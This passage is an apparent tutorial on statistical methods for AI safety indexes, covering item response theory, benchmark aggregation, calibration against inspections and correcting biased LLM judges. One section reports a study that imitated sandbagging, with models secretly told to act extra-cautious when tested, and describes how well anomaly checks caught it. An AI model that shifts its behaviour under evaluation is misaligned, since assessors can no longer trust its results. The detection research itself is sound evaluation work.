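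Using principal components probably made little difference. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, one of its authors expected a simple average of the capability benchmarks to give similar results. A reader raised the more serious objection that newer models may have been both more capable and better trained in safety, so the correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. The author agreed that the correlations depend on the models chosen and may not hold for later ones.

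An indicator that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, since a medical chatbot does need to know medicine. But an assessor should calculate the finished index's correlation with general capability before calling the index a measure of safety. Adjusting for capability is a separate, harder step.

### Item response theory

An index can also weight individual questions. *Item response theory*, which test designers developed for human exams, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's level together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a system answers a question safely is:

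P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's level, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination and e is about 2.718. A system whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as the level rises. If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, systems at levels 1 and −1 have 88% and 12% chances of answering it safely. If its discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which system is safer.

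A computer program searches for the system levels and the question difficulties and discriminations that best fit the systems' answers, which are the only data needed. A question that every system passes doesn't help distinguish between systems. Safe answers to highly discriminating questions raise a system's level most.

The method can also separate systems that all score near 100%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 items. A score of 95.7% meant 43 unsafe answers, and a score of 99.9% meant one. The two-parameter item response model placed systems with these two scores nearly five units apart on its scale.

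This form of the method assumes that a single level determines a system's chances on every question. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested that assumption on HELM Safety, a public ranking of models that averages five benchmarks. Four of the five concern harmful requests, but models passed over 90% of the items on three of those, so only HarmBench varied much among the four. The researchers hid some of 81 models' HarmBench answers and tried to predict them. Predictions improved when each model had separate levels for plain requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

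The copyright items, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it in training. Two models with the same HarmBench score could therefore differ a good deal in how readily they help with dangerous requests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's capabilities index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now combines 41 of them. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

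score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination.

Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the method relies on overlaps between the sets of benchmarks used for different models. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. Another model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 50%. Its capability must equal that benchmark's difficulty, which is 10 points above the first model's capability. The formula therefore predicts that it would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

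The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that the current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark is most informative. A benchmark's slope, or how sharply expected scores rise with capability, also matters. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but when a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

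Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore a tenth of the gap between the two older models.

One number works fairly well for capability because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests that combining benchmarks helps, although the comparison is with another test rather than with direct inspection.

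The index still does not capture specialisation. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text.

### The UK study of eight safety benchmarks

Safety is harder to express in one number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a level for each model on each of the eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between those levels. One factor explained 47% of the variation among 134 models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

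The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost useless for predicting how truthful it is. The third factor is less certain, since some statistical criteria favoured two factors. It is also based on AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that used text matching to score answers, so it could partly reflect that scoring method.

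The full suite has 5,255 questions, so running it on 400 systems would produce about 2.1 million answers. The study built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three factors, which would reduce the total to 30,000. For models that were not used to select the questions, rankings from the short tests correlated with those from the longer tests at 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

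Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the previous answers, did even better on some benchmarks. About ten questions reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1–3% of the usual cost. Spagliardi and colleagues also found that costs fell by at least 80% on each benchmark where a short test could reach a correlation above 0.9.

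Careful selection matters most when the test is very short. With 50 questions, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Finding out which questions are informative also requires running the full benchmarks on many models first, and repeating this as models change. And a short test can only reproduce the longer one's results, so if HarmBench predicts little about harm in real use, ten of its questions will predict no more.

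The study also looked for models that manipulate their results. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. In a safety test, a model can do something similar by withholding harmful answers it would normally give. The researchers imitated this with hidden instructions telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to be cautious on every question, some only in their weakest category, and some only when a certain phrase appeared.

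One check flags improbable combinations of answers. A model that refuses requests most models comply with, but complies with requests nearly all refuse, is suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. At a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of genuine models, this check caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because their answers resembled those of an ordinary, stricter model. Comparing a model's level with its own earlier results caught 84% of these consistently cautious runs. Together the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind, though there were only about 30 runs of each.

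These results may be too optimistic for a model that has learned to deceive its testers. The study used instructions rather than training, and a model that had been unusually cautious in every test since its release would have no honest earlier result for comparison. Even if all 400 systems were honest, the first check would flag about 40 of them, and these false alarms would use up two-fifths of the assessor's inspections.

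The same methods can detect when a model has changed but kept its name. On 34% of TruthfulQA questions, one online service gave different results than it had two months earlier, while the researchers expected about 2% from ordinary variation. An index should therefore record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

### Averages, minimums and minimum standards

Once the weights are settled, the assessor still has to decide how far a good score on one part may compensate for a bad score on another. Here are three more invented systems, with scores out of 100 and equal weights:

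| System | Medical advice | Privacy | Refusing weapons help | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 98 | 96 | 25 | 73 | 62 | 25 |
| T | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| U | 90 | 66 | 60 | 72 | 71 | 60 |

S has the highest average score, although it usually helps with weapons. It also has by far the lowest minimum score. The geometric mean (for three scores, the cube root of their product) falls between the average and the minimum because it penalises uneven scores but still counts the good ones.

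Changing the weights can't fully solve the problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that, in any weighted average with at least two parts, a system that scores zero on the critical part can still average higher than one that doesn't. For example, if the critical part has a weight of 20%, a system that scores zero on it and 100 on everything else averages 80, which beats a system that scores 75 on everything. Giving the critical part more weight makes this harder but not impossible.

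A geometric mean can also count capability as a risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which deals with evidence under the European Union's code of practice for AI, lets users combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

With *w* at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets √(90 × 40) = 60. A less capable model with scores of 70 and 20 gets about 75, although it behaves less safely. This ranking may be reasonable for an assessor who worries about the worst a system could do, but it would be misleading as a measure of behaviour. At *w* = 1, the safety score has no effect.

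The minimum is cautious but sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true score is 70 on every part and each test's random error has a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of three results will average about 62 and the lowest of ten about 55. A system could look more dangerous just because it took more tests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares five rules for combining three grades of an AI audit, across all 64 combinations. Averaging greatly overstated the assurance the audits gave. Among the rules that rarely overstated it, which included the minimum and the product of the grades, the minimum understated it least.

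For safety, a sensible compromise is to set a minimum standard for each critical part and use the average only to rank systems that meet all of them. S would then go straight to inspection, whatever its average. If a system narrowly misses a standard, the assessor can repeat that test before using an inspection on it.

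## Calibrating the index against inspected cases

An assessor can learn little from an index score of 70 without knowing how systems with that score do under inspection. The assessor therefore inspects some of the 400 systems, fits a formula that predicts inspection results from index scores, and tests the formula on systems not used to fit it.

### Drawing the inspected sample

The simplest method is to pick 100 of the 400 systems at random, so that each has a one in four chance of inspection. This is fair, but it spends many inspections on systems whose results the index can already predict well. *Stratified sampling* divides the systems into groups by index score and picks at random within each group. The assessor can then inspect a larger share of the systems about which the index is most uncertain, such as those close to a minimum standard. Here is an invented example:

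| Index score | Systems | Inspections | Chance of inspection | Unsafe systems found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 20 | 1 in 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Middle | 120 | 60 | 1 in 2 | 24 | 48 |
| High | 200 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 |

The inspectors found 40 unsafe systems in 100 inspections, but this 40% rate doesn't apply to all 400 systems, because high-scoring systems make up half of the full list and only a fifth of the sample. The assessor corrects for this by weighting each inspected system by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a system counts four times in the low group, twice in the middle group and ten times in the high group. That gives an estimated 118 unsafe systems, or 29.5% of the list. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is 3.2 percentage points. It would be about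 4.0 if the 100 systems had been picked at random from the whole list.

The drawback is an imprecise estimate for the high-scoring group. Finding one unsafe system among the 20 inspected is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so as many as 50 of the group's 200 systems could be unsafe. That matters a lot if the assessor plans to clear the group without inspection. For the most precise overall estimate, the assessor should sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its inspection results. Here that means inspecting 25 low-scoring, 43 middle and 32 high-scoring systems. Nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand, but last year's results are a reasonable guide.

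Before drawing the sample, the assessor should give every system some chance of being inspected and record that chance. If inspectors never examine high-scoring systems, no weighting can reveal how many of them are unsafe. Systems inspected because of an accident or a tip-off don't belong in the calibration, since their chance of selection is unknown. If a developer refuses access, the assessor should record the result as missing and not substitute a more willing developer, whose system may well be safer.

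### Fitting the formula and testing it

When inspectors give scores, the assessor can fit a regression line like the one in the first section. When they only decide whether a system is safe or unsafe, a straight line can predict impossible probabilities, such as −5%. *Logistic regression* avoids this with the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

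Here *x* is the index score. A computer program finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the inspectors' verdicts most probable. If *a* is 6 and *b* is −0.1, a system that scores 40 has an 88% chance of being unsafe, one that scores 60 has a 50% chance, and one that scores 80 has a 12% chance.

A formula nearly always fits the cases behind it better than it fits new ones, so it should be tested on other cases. With only 100 inspections, setting aside 30 for the test leaves just 70 for fitting the formula. *Cross-validation* makes better use of them. The assessor divides the 100 systems into five groups of 20, fits the formula on four groups, and predicts the results of the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every system a prediction from a formula fitted without it. Systems that share an underlying model should stay in the same group. Otherwise the formula will be tested on near-copies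 of systems it was fitted to, which makes the test too easy.

The assessor then fits a second line, this time from predictions to actual results:

actual score = α + β × predicted score

If the predictions are right on average at every level, the *calibration intercept* α is 0 and the *calibration slope* β is 1. If the slope is instead 0.5 and the intercept is 25, systems with a predicted score of 70 average 60 under inspection, and systems with a predicted score of 30 average 40. These predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a formula with many indicators is fitted to few inspected cases. If the slope is above 1, the predictions are not extreme enough.

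The intercept is easy to misread when the slope isn't 1. In this example it is 25, yet predictions of 50 are correct. Comparing the average prediction with the average result is a better way to check the overall level. For logistic regression, the assessor makes the same checks on log odds, log[P / (1 − P)], instead of scores. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a predicted 88% chance of being unsafe would really be about 73%.

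These estimates need a fair number of cases. If predictions and results have a correlation of 0.6 and the true slope is 1, an estimate from 30 systems has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. An assessor who got 0.75 couldn't tell whether the true slope differed from 1.

### The Remote Labor Index judge

Even good cross-validation results provide little information about new kinds of systems. The automatic judge that overrated AI agents' freelance work in the Remote Labor Index failed in this way. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in a paper of the same name. It has 240 projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human graders compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three graders decide each case by majority vote and agree 94.4%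 of the time, but two graders who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the index with Scale Labs, reported an attempt to automate the grading. Its report, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes the judge as an advanced AI agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The researchers calibrated the judge on four earlier models: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of these models' work, so the researchers set a single threshold at which the judge accepted about 3%. They then ran the judge on two models that had not been used in the calibration.

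| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge still put both new models well above the older ones, and its rank correlation with the human graders was 0.90. Chance can't explain the gap between the judge's figures and the human ones, because the human figure for GPT-5.5 is based on 240 projects and has a margin of error of only about three points.

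The judge's error rate must also have changed. It accepted about 3% of the earlier models' work, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of their bad work. Humans rejected 93.75% of GPT-5.5's work. Even if the judge accepted everything that the humans accepted, the remaining 11.7 percentage points of its acceptances came from that 93.75%. It therefore accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work, about four times its highest possible rate for the earlier models.

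The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open specialised files and competently use professional software, which is what current agents are worst at. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that couldn't operate the 3D software would not notice that the picture misrepresented the model.

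This explains why the judge makes mistakes, but not fully why it made more of them with newer models. One likely reason is that earlier agents often failed in ways that a judge needs little expertise to spot. Scale Labs found incomplete work in 35.7% of the failed projects it analysed, and corrupt files or other technical faults in 17.6%. Another possible reason is that, for the newer models, the researchers added a second AI agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Work that has passed one AI critic may also be more likely to pass an AI judge, even without any intention to deceive it. The published results don't separate these explanations.

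The calibration was also very limited. A single threshold can match the overall acceptance rate even if the judge and the humans accept different pieces of work. Humans had accepted only 2.5% to 4.2% of each earlier model's work, so the researchers had almost no information about how the judge would respond to better models.

Human graders have since scored a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported an interim result of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects graded before the US government restricted access to the model. The figure is now 15.8%, the highest on Scale Labs' leaderboard. Scale Labs still grades everything by hand, and no improved judge has replaced the first one.

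### Correcting an average with prediction-powered inference

An assessor can still use a biased judge by having humans check part of its work. Suppose the question is how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. The judge can read thousands of transcripts, while human experts have time for 200. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average over the large set and subtract its average error in the set that humans checked:

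estimate = judge's average on the unchecked cases − average of (judge − human) on the checked cases

However inaccurate the judge is, the estimate will be right on average as long as the checked cases are a random sample from the same population as the others and nobody has used them to build or tune the judge. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

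Here are invented results for 200 randomly chosen transcripts:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Judge: safe | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The judge flags 12% of these transcripts and the humans flag 7%, so the judge's rate is 5 points too high. The judge also flags 12% of 2,000 further transcripts that no human has checked. The corrected estimate for those is 12% − 5% = 7%.

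The humans' checks alone also give 7%, so the judge is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise. Without the judge, the standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), or 1.8 points. With the correction, the squared standard error is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the 200 checked transcripts, plus the variance of its verdicts divided by the 2,000 unchecked ones. The error is +1 in 14 of the checked transcripts, −1 in four and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0875. The variance of the verdicts is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056. The standard error is then √(0.0875/200 + 0.1056/2,000), or 2.2 points, so the judge makes the estimate less precise.

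Using the judge has made the estimate worse. Its errors vary more than the humans' verdicts do (0.0875 against 0.0651), so measuring the average error on 200 transcripts is harder than measuring the unsafe share directly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unchecked cases − judge's average on the checked cases)

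A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight with the smallest standard error, for *n* checked and *N* unchecked cases, is:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

Direct inspection and the judge both flag 10 of the 200 checked transcripts, or 5%, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.07 × 0.12 = 0.0416. The weight is 0.0416 / (1.1 × 0.1056), or about 0.36, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The estimate remains 7% because the judge flagged the same share of the checked and unchecked transcripts. If it had flagged 15% of the unchecked transcripts, the original method would have given 10% and the tuned one about 8.1%. The tuned estimate rises less because a judge this inaccurate provides only weak evidence that the checked sample contained unusually few unsafe answers.

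The benefit depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's and the humans' verdicts. Compared with human checks alone, the tuned method multiplies the variance by:

1 − r² / (1 + n/N)

In the example, *r* is about 0.5, so the factor is 0.77 and the 200 checks are worth about 259. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 760. More unchecked transcripts would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would only make the 200 checks worth 267.

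When the unchecked cases far outnumber the checked ones, the share of human work saved is *r*². Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this to choose between automatic measures of translation quality. To compare two translation systems, they correlate the human and automatic *differences* in score on the same text, then square the result. If the square is 0.4, the measure saves about 40% of the human grading at the same precision. Even a measure that tends to be wrong can help, because squaring a negative correlation removes the minus sign. Gao and colleagues also caution that the usual standard errors are unreliable in small samples, so those in the chatbot example, which has only 14 unsafe transcripts, are approximate.

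The same arithmetic limits how much human grading the Remote Labor Index judge could have saved. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, and the humans accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every piece the humans did, the correlation between their verdicts could not have exceeded 0.55, so at that threshold it could have saved at most about 31% of the human grading. A stricter threshold might have saved more, but the researchers would have needed human grades of GPT-5.5's work to find it.

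*Sensitivity and specificity* provide another correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a set of human-checked cases and uses them to adjust the judge's raw rate. In the example, the judge flags 10 of the 14 unsafe transcripts, a sensitivity of 71%, and clears 172 of the 186 safe ones, a specificity of 92%. The adjusted rate is:

(judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

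When the judge's rate is 12%, this method also gives 7%. When it is 15%, the method gives 11.7%, more than either version of prediction-powered inference, because it treats the whole rise as a real increase in unsafe answers. That assumption suits a later month of transcripts, in which the chatbot may have become less safe, but only if the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. The Remote Labor Index judge's error rates changed, so using the rates from earlier models to adjust its results for GPT-5.5 would have failed too.

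The assessor of the 400 systems can also use prediction-powered inference on the index, after fitting a formula that converts index scores into predicted inspection scores. But fitting the formula on the same 100 inspected systems breaks the rule against tuning on the checked cases, and its errors will look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) rotates the inspected cases, much as in cross-validation, so that each error comes from a formula fitted without that case. This gives more precise results than setting aside some inspections only for fitting. In a stratified sample, the assessor should make the correction within each group, then weight the groups by size.

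### Judging models stronger than the judge

Automatic judges help least with new models that are better than the judge, and these are often the models an assessor most wants to measure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of human checks needed by more than half. The theorem covers yes-or-no grades, such as whether an answer is correct or safe.

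A judge that marks models by whether they agree with it can give the better model the lower score. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and five more. On the remaining 15, it and the judge are both wrong and therefore agree, so it scores 95. Model B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more. Of the other 20 questions, it agrees with the judge only on the five it gets wrong, so it scores 85. Model B scores lower because the judge marks correct answers as mistakes wherever its own answers are wrong. For model B, the squared correlation between the judge's marks on individual answers and their actual correctness is below 0.01, so the judge would save almost no human work.

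High agreement with humans doesn't rule this out. In the transcript example, the judge and the humans agree on 182 of 200 transcripts, or 91%, yet their judgments have a correlation of only 0.5. Dorner and colleagues show that 91% agreement allows a bias of up to 9 points in either direction. If the bias differs between two models, the judge could rank them in the wrong order unless their true scores are more than 18 points apart, and leading models often differ by only a few points.

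In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that using a model as a judge cut the number of inspected cases needed by more than half, and it did so only when one of the best models judged a much weaker one. The theorem concerns the gap between the judge and the model it grades, and both are far better today.

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check, but this is less true of open-ended work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's ability at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task, even if comparing answers is easier than writing them. The Remote Labor Index supports this argument, since its judge could refer to the professional's finished work and still accepted far too much.

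*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tries to make a weak judge more effective by having stronger models debate in front of it, so that the judge has arguments to assess as well as an answer. The paper notes that known biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever comes first, could also affect a judge of debates. An assessor who used this method would still need human verdicts on some of the debates to check how well it worked.

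Running a judge again on the same items is an easy check, but consistent verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. That much instability needs attention. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges were highly consistent and only weakly correlated with human graders. It also cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings better than one large judge. A mixed panel is less likely to favour one developer's style, though its members may still share a weakness, such as not being able to use 3D software.

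The cost of the automatic judge also matters. In one file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 calls to automatic judges cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself. A judge that has a correlation of 0.5 with human experts saves at most a quarter of their work, so an assessor should compare the judge's cost with the cost of that quarter.

### When to recalibrate

New models need new inspections because they can make different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to share one calibration across models by default, to justify any sharing, and to treat a clear difference in the judge's accuracy between two models as a strong warning. The assessor can look for such a difference before doing a full recalibration. If the judge's 17.9% acceptance rate covers all 240 projects, it accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's, at least 28 of them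 wrongly. Checking ten of the 43 at random would almost certainly have exposed several mistakes. This check finds only work that the judge wrongly accepted, so the assessor should also have humans inspect some of the work it rejected.

For an index with numerical scores, the assessor can inspect 25 randomly chosen new systems and compare the average prediction with the average result. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average error has a standard error of 2, so a shift of 5 points or more would usually be detectable. It's best to decide in advance how large a shift will trigger recalibration, because an inconvenient result is tempting to explain away.

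A calibration can become inaccurate when systems are put to a new use, even if the systems and the judge stay the same. Suppose a judge misses 10% of a chatbot's unsafe answers in English and 40% in other languages. If one unsafe answer in ten is in another language, the judge misses 13% overall. If the chatbot then launches abroad and half of its unsafe answers are in other languages, the judge misses 25%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that such uneven performance can bias results, and allows for different error rates in different parts of the data. An assessor who has checked enough cases in each language can reweight the existing results for the new mix, but a language with no inspected cases requires new inspections.

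New graders also change the standard the index is supposed to predict. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on expert graders, acknowledges that another group of experts would give different numbers. Adding new models also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. The assessor should therefore keep the material from some earlier inspections and have new graders assess it without seeing the old verdicts. If they score the same 20 systems 6 points lower on average, a similar drop in this year's results probably comes from the graders, not the systems. The assessor should make the same comparison after an update to an automatic judge, even if its developer keeps the old name.

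## Reading correlation and regression correctly

After calibrating an index, an assessor still has to decide whether it correlates strongly enough with inspection results for its intended use. A correlation of 0.7 may be enough for choosing which systems to inspect but far too low for judging a single system. Converting the correlation into a more practical measure, such as the share of unsafe systems the index would catch, helps with this decision.

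### How many unsafe systems an index catches

Suppose the assessor wants to find the 40 least safe of the 400 systems by inspecting those with the lowest index scores. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) has tables for a similar problem, in which an employer hires the applicants with the best test scores. The tables assume that both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetrical, the tables work equally well for finding the worst cases. The middle column below comes from the tables, and the same method gives the last column.

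| Correlation | Share of the 40 found with 40 inspections | Share found with 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 96% |

With a correlation of 0.7 and 100 inspections, the assessor would find about 30 of the 40. Noisy inspections lower the observed correlation, so the index may be somewhat better at finding the truly least safe systems than the table shows.

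An index may also perform worse than its correlation suggests if the data aren't normally distributed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, personnelSelectionUtility's guide to software that estimates selection outcomes from correlations, advises users to treat normality as an assumption and check how much the results depend on it. If a few dangerous systems score very high on the index, perhaps because their developers trained them on the tests, the overall correlation may hardly change, but the index will miss the systems that matter most.

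Taylor and Russell wrote their paper because they thought psychologists were too pessimistic about modest correlations. Psychologists at the time usually judged a test by the typical size of its prediction errors, which is proportional to √(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5, the errors are only 13% smaller than with no test, which makes the test look almost worthless. But if half of a firm's current employees are satisfactory and it hires only the top 30% of applicants on that test, 74% of the new employees should be satisfactory. Both calculations are correct, but the employer needs a better group of employees, which is much easier to get than an accurate prediction for each applicant.

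### Why one system is hard to predict

The usual measure of how well a regression line fits is R², the share of the variation in inspection scores that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For the five invented systems in the first section, the line's errors are 2, 2, −4, −6 and 6 points. Their squares add up to 96, and the squared distances from the average add up to 346, so R² is 1 − 96/346, or 0.72. With a single index, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation. An R² of 0.72 doesn't mean that the index is right about 72% of systems.

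A correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49. If inspection scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the errors around the line have a standard deviation, *s*, of about 10.8. Suppose the assessor fitted the line to 100 systems. There are now two margins of error:

margin for the average system with this index score = t × s × √(1/n + d)

margin for one new system with this index score = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d)

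Here *t* is about 2 for a 95% interval, and *d* is the squared distance of a system's index score from the average index score, divided by the sum of these squared distances for all the inspected systems. At the average index score, *d* is zero, so the two margins are about 2 and 21 points. If the line predicts 60, the average inspection score of such systems probably lies between 58 and 62, but any one of them could score between 39 and 81. About 18% of them would score below a minimum standard of 50.

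More inspections would shrink only the margin for the average. With 10,000 inspected systems, the assessor would know the average to within 0.2 points, but the margin for a single system would still be 21 points. Only a better index or less noisy inspections can reduce that. When a developer publishes a graph with a narrow shaded band around the line, the band usually shows the margin for the average, which is little help in judging the developer's own product.

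### Correlations from a few models

Many comparisons of AI tests include only ten or twenty models. To find the margin of error of a Pearson correlation, statisticians convert it to a scale on which errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For *r* = 0.7, *z* is 0.867. With ten models the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.13 to 1.61. Converting back gives correlations from 0.13 to 0.92. If the true correlation were at the bottom of that range, inspectors using the index to choose 40 inspections would find about 14% of the least safe tenth. If it were at the top, they would find over 70%. With 100 models, the interval for the correlation would be 0.58 to 0.79.

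*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and uses 15. It puts the standard error of a rank correlation from 15 models at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, as the paper says, but two unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.4 by chance. Ten models are therefore too few for deciding which systems can go without inspection.

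### Which models are in the sample

A correlation also depends on how much the systems in the sample differ. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.7 with inspection results across all 400 systems, but the assessor inspects only some of them, choosing by index score. With *u* for the index's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation across all systems, the expected correlation in the sample is:

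sample correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

| Systems inspected | *u* | Correlation in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Only the higher-scoring half | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| A random selection | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Only the lowest and highest quarters | 1.36 | 0.80 |

The index is equally good in all three cases. If the true relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the regression line and the typical error around it also stay the same, so they are safer to compare between samples than correlations are.

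Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, a report for the US Air Force, recommend reversing the calculation to estimate the correlation in the whole population. In a study they cite, researchers recalculated how well aptitude scores predicted results as they narrowed the group from everyone to the top tenth. The correlation fell steadily, and the corrected figures were always closer to the full group's correlation than the uncorrected ones. Some psychologists object to such corrections. One argued that airlines never test a random sample of the public, so a correlation corrected to that population is irrelevant to hiring pilots. Carretta and Ree answer that the right population is the people who apply.

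An assessor screening all 400 AI systems needs the correlation across all 400, but a company choosing among the three best models needs to know how well the index separates models that are nearly equal, which is harder. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that shortened benchmarks agreed with the full versions more often when the compared models' performance was further apart. A high correlation from a panel that includes both tiny and leading models may therefore be a poor guide to how well the index separates the leading ones.

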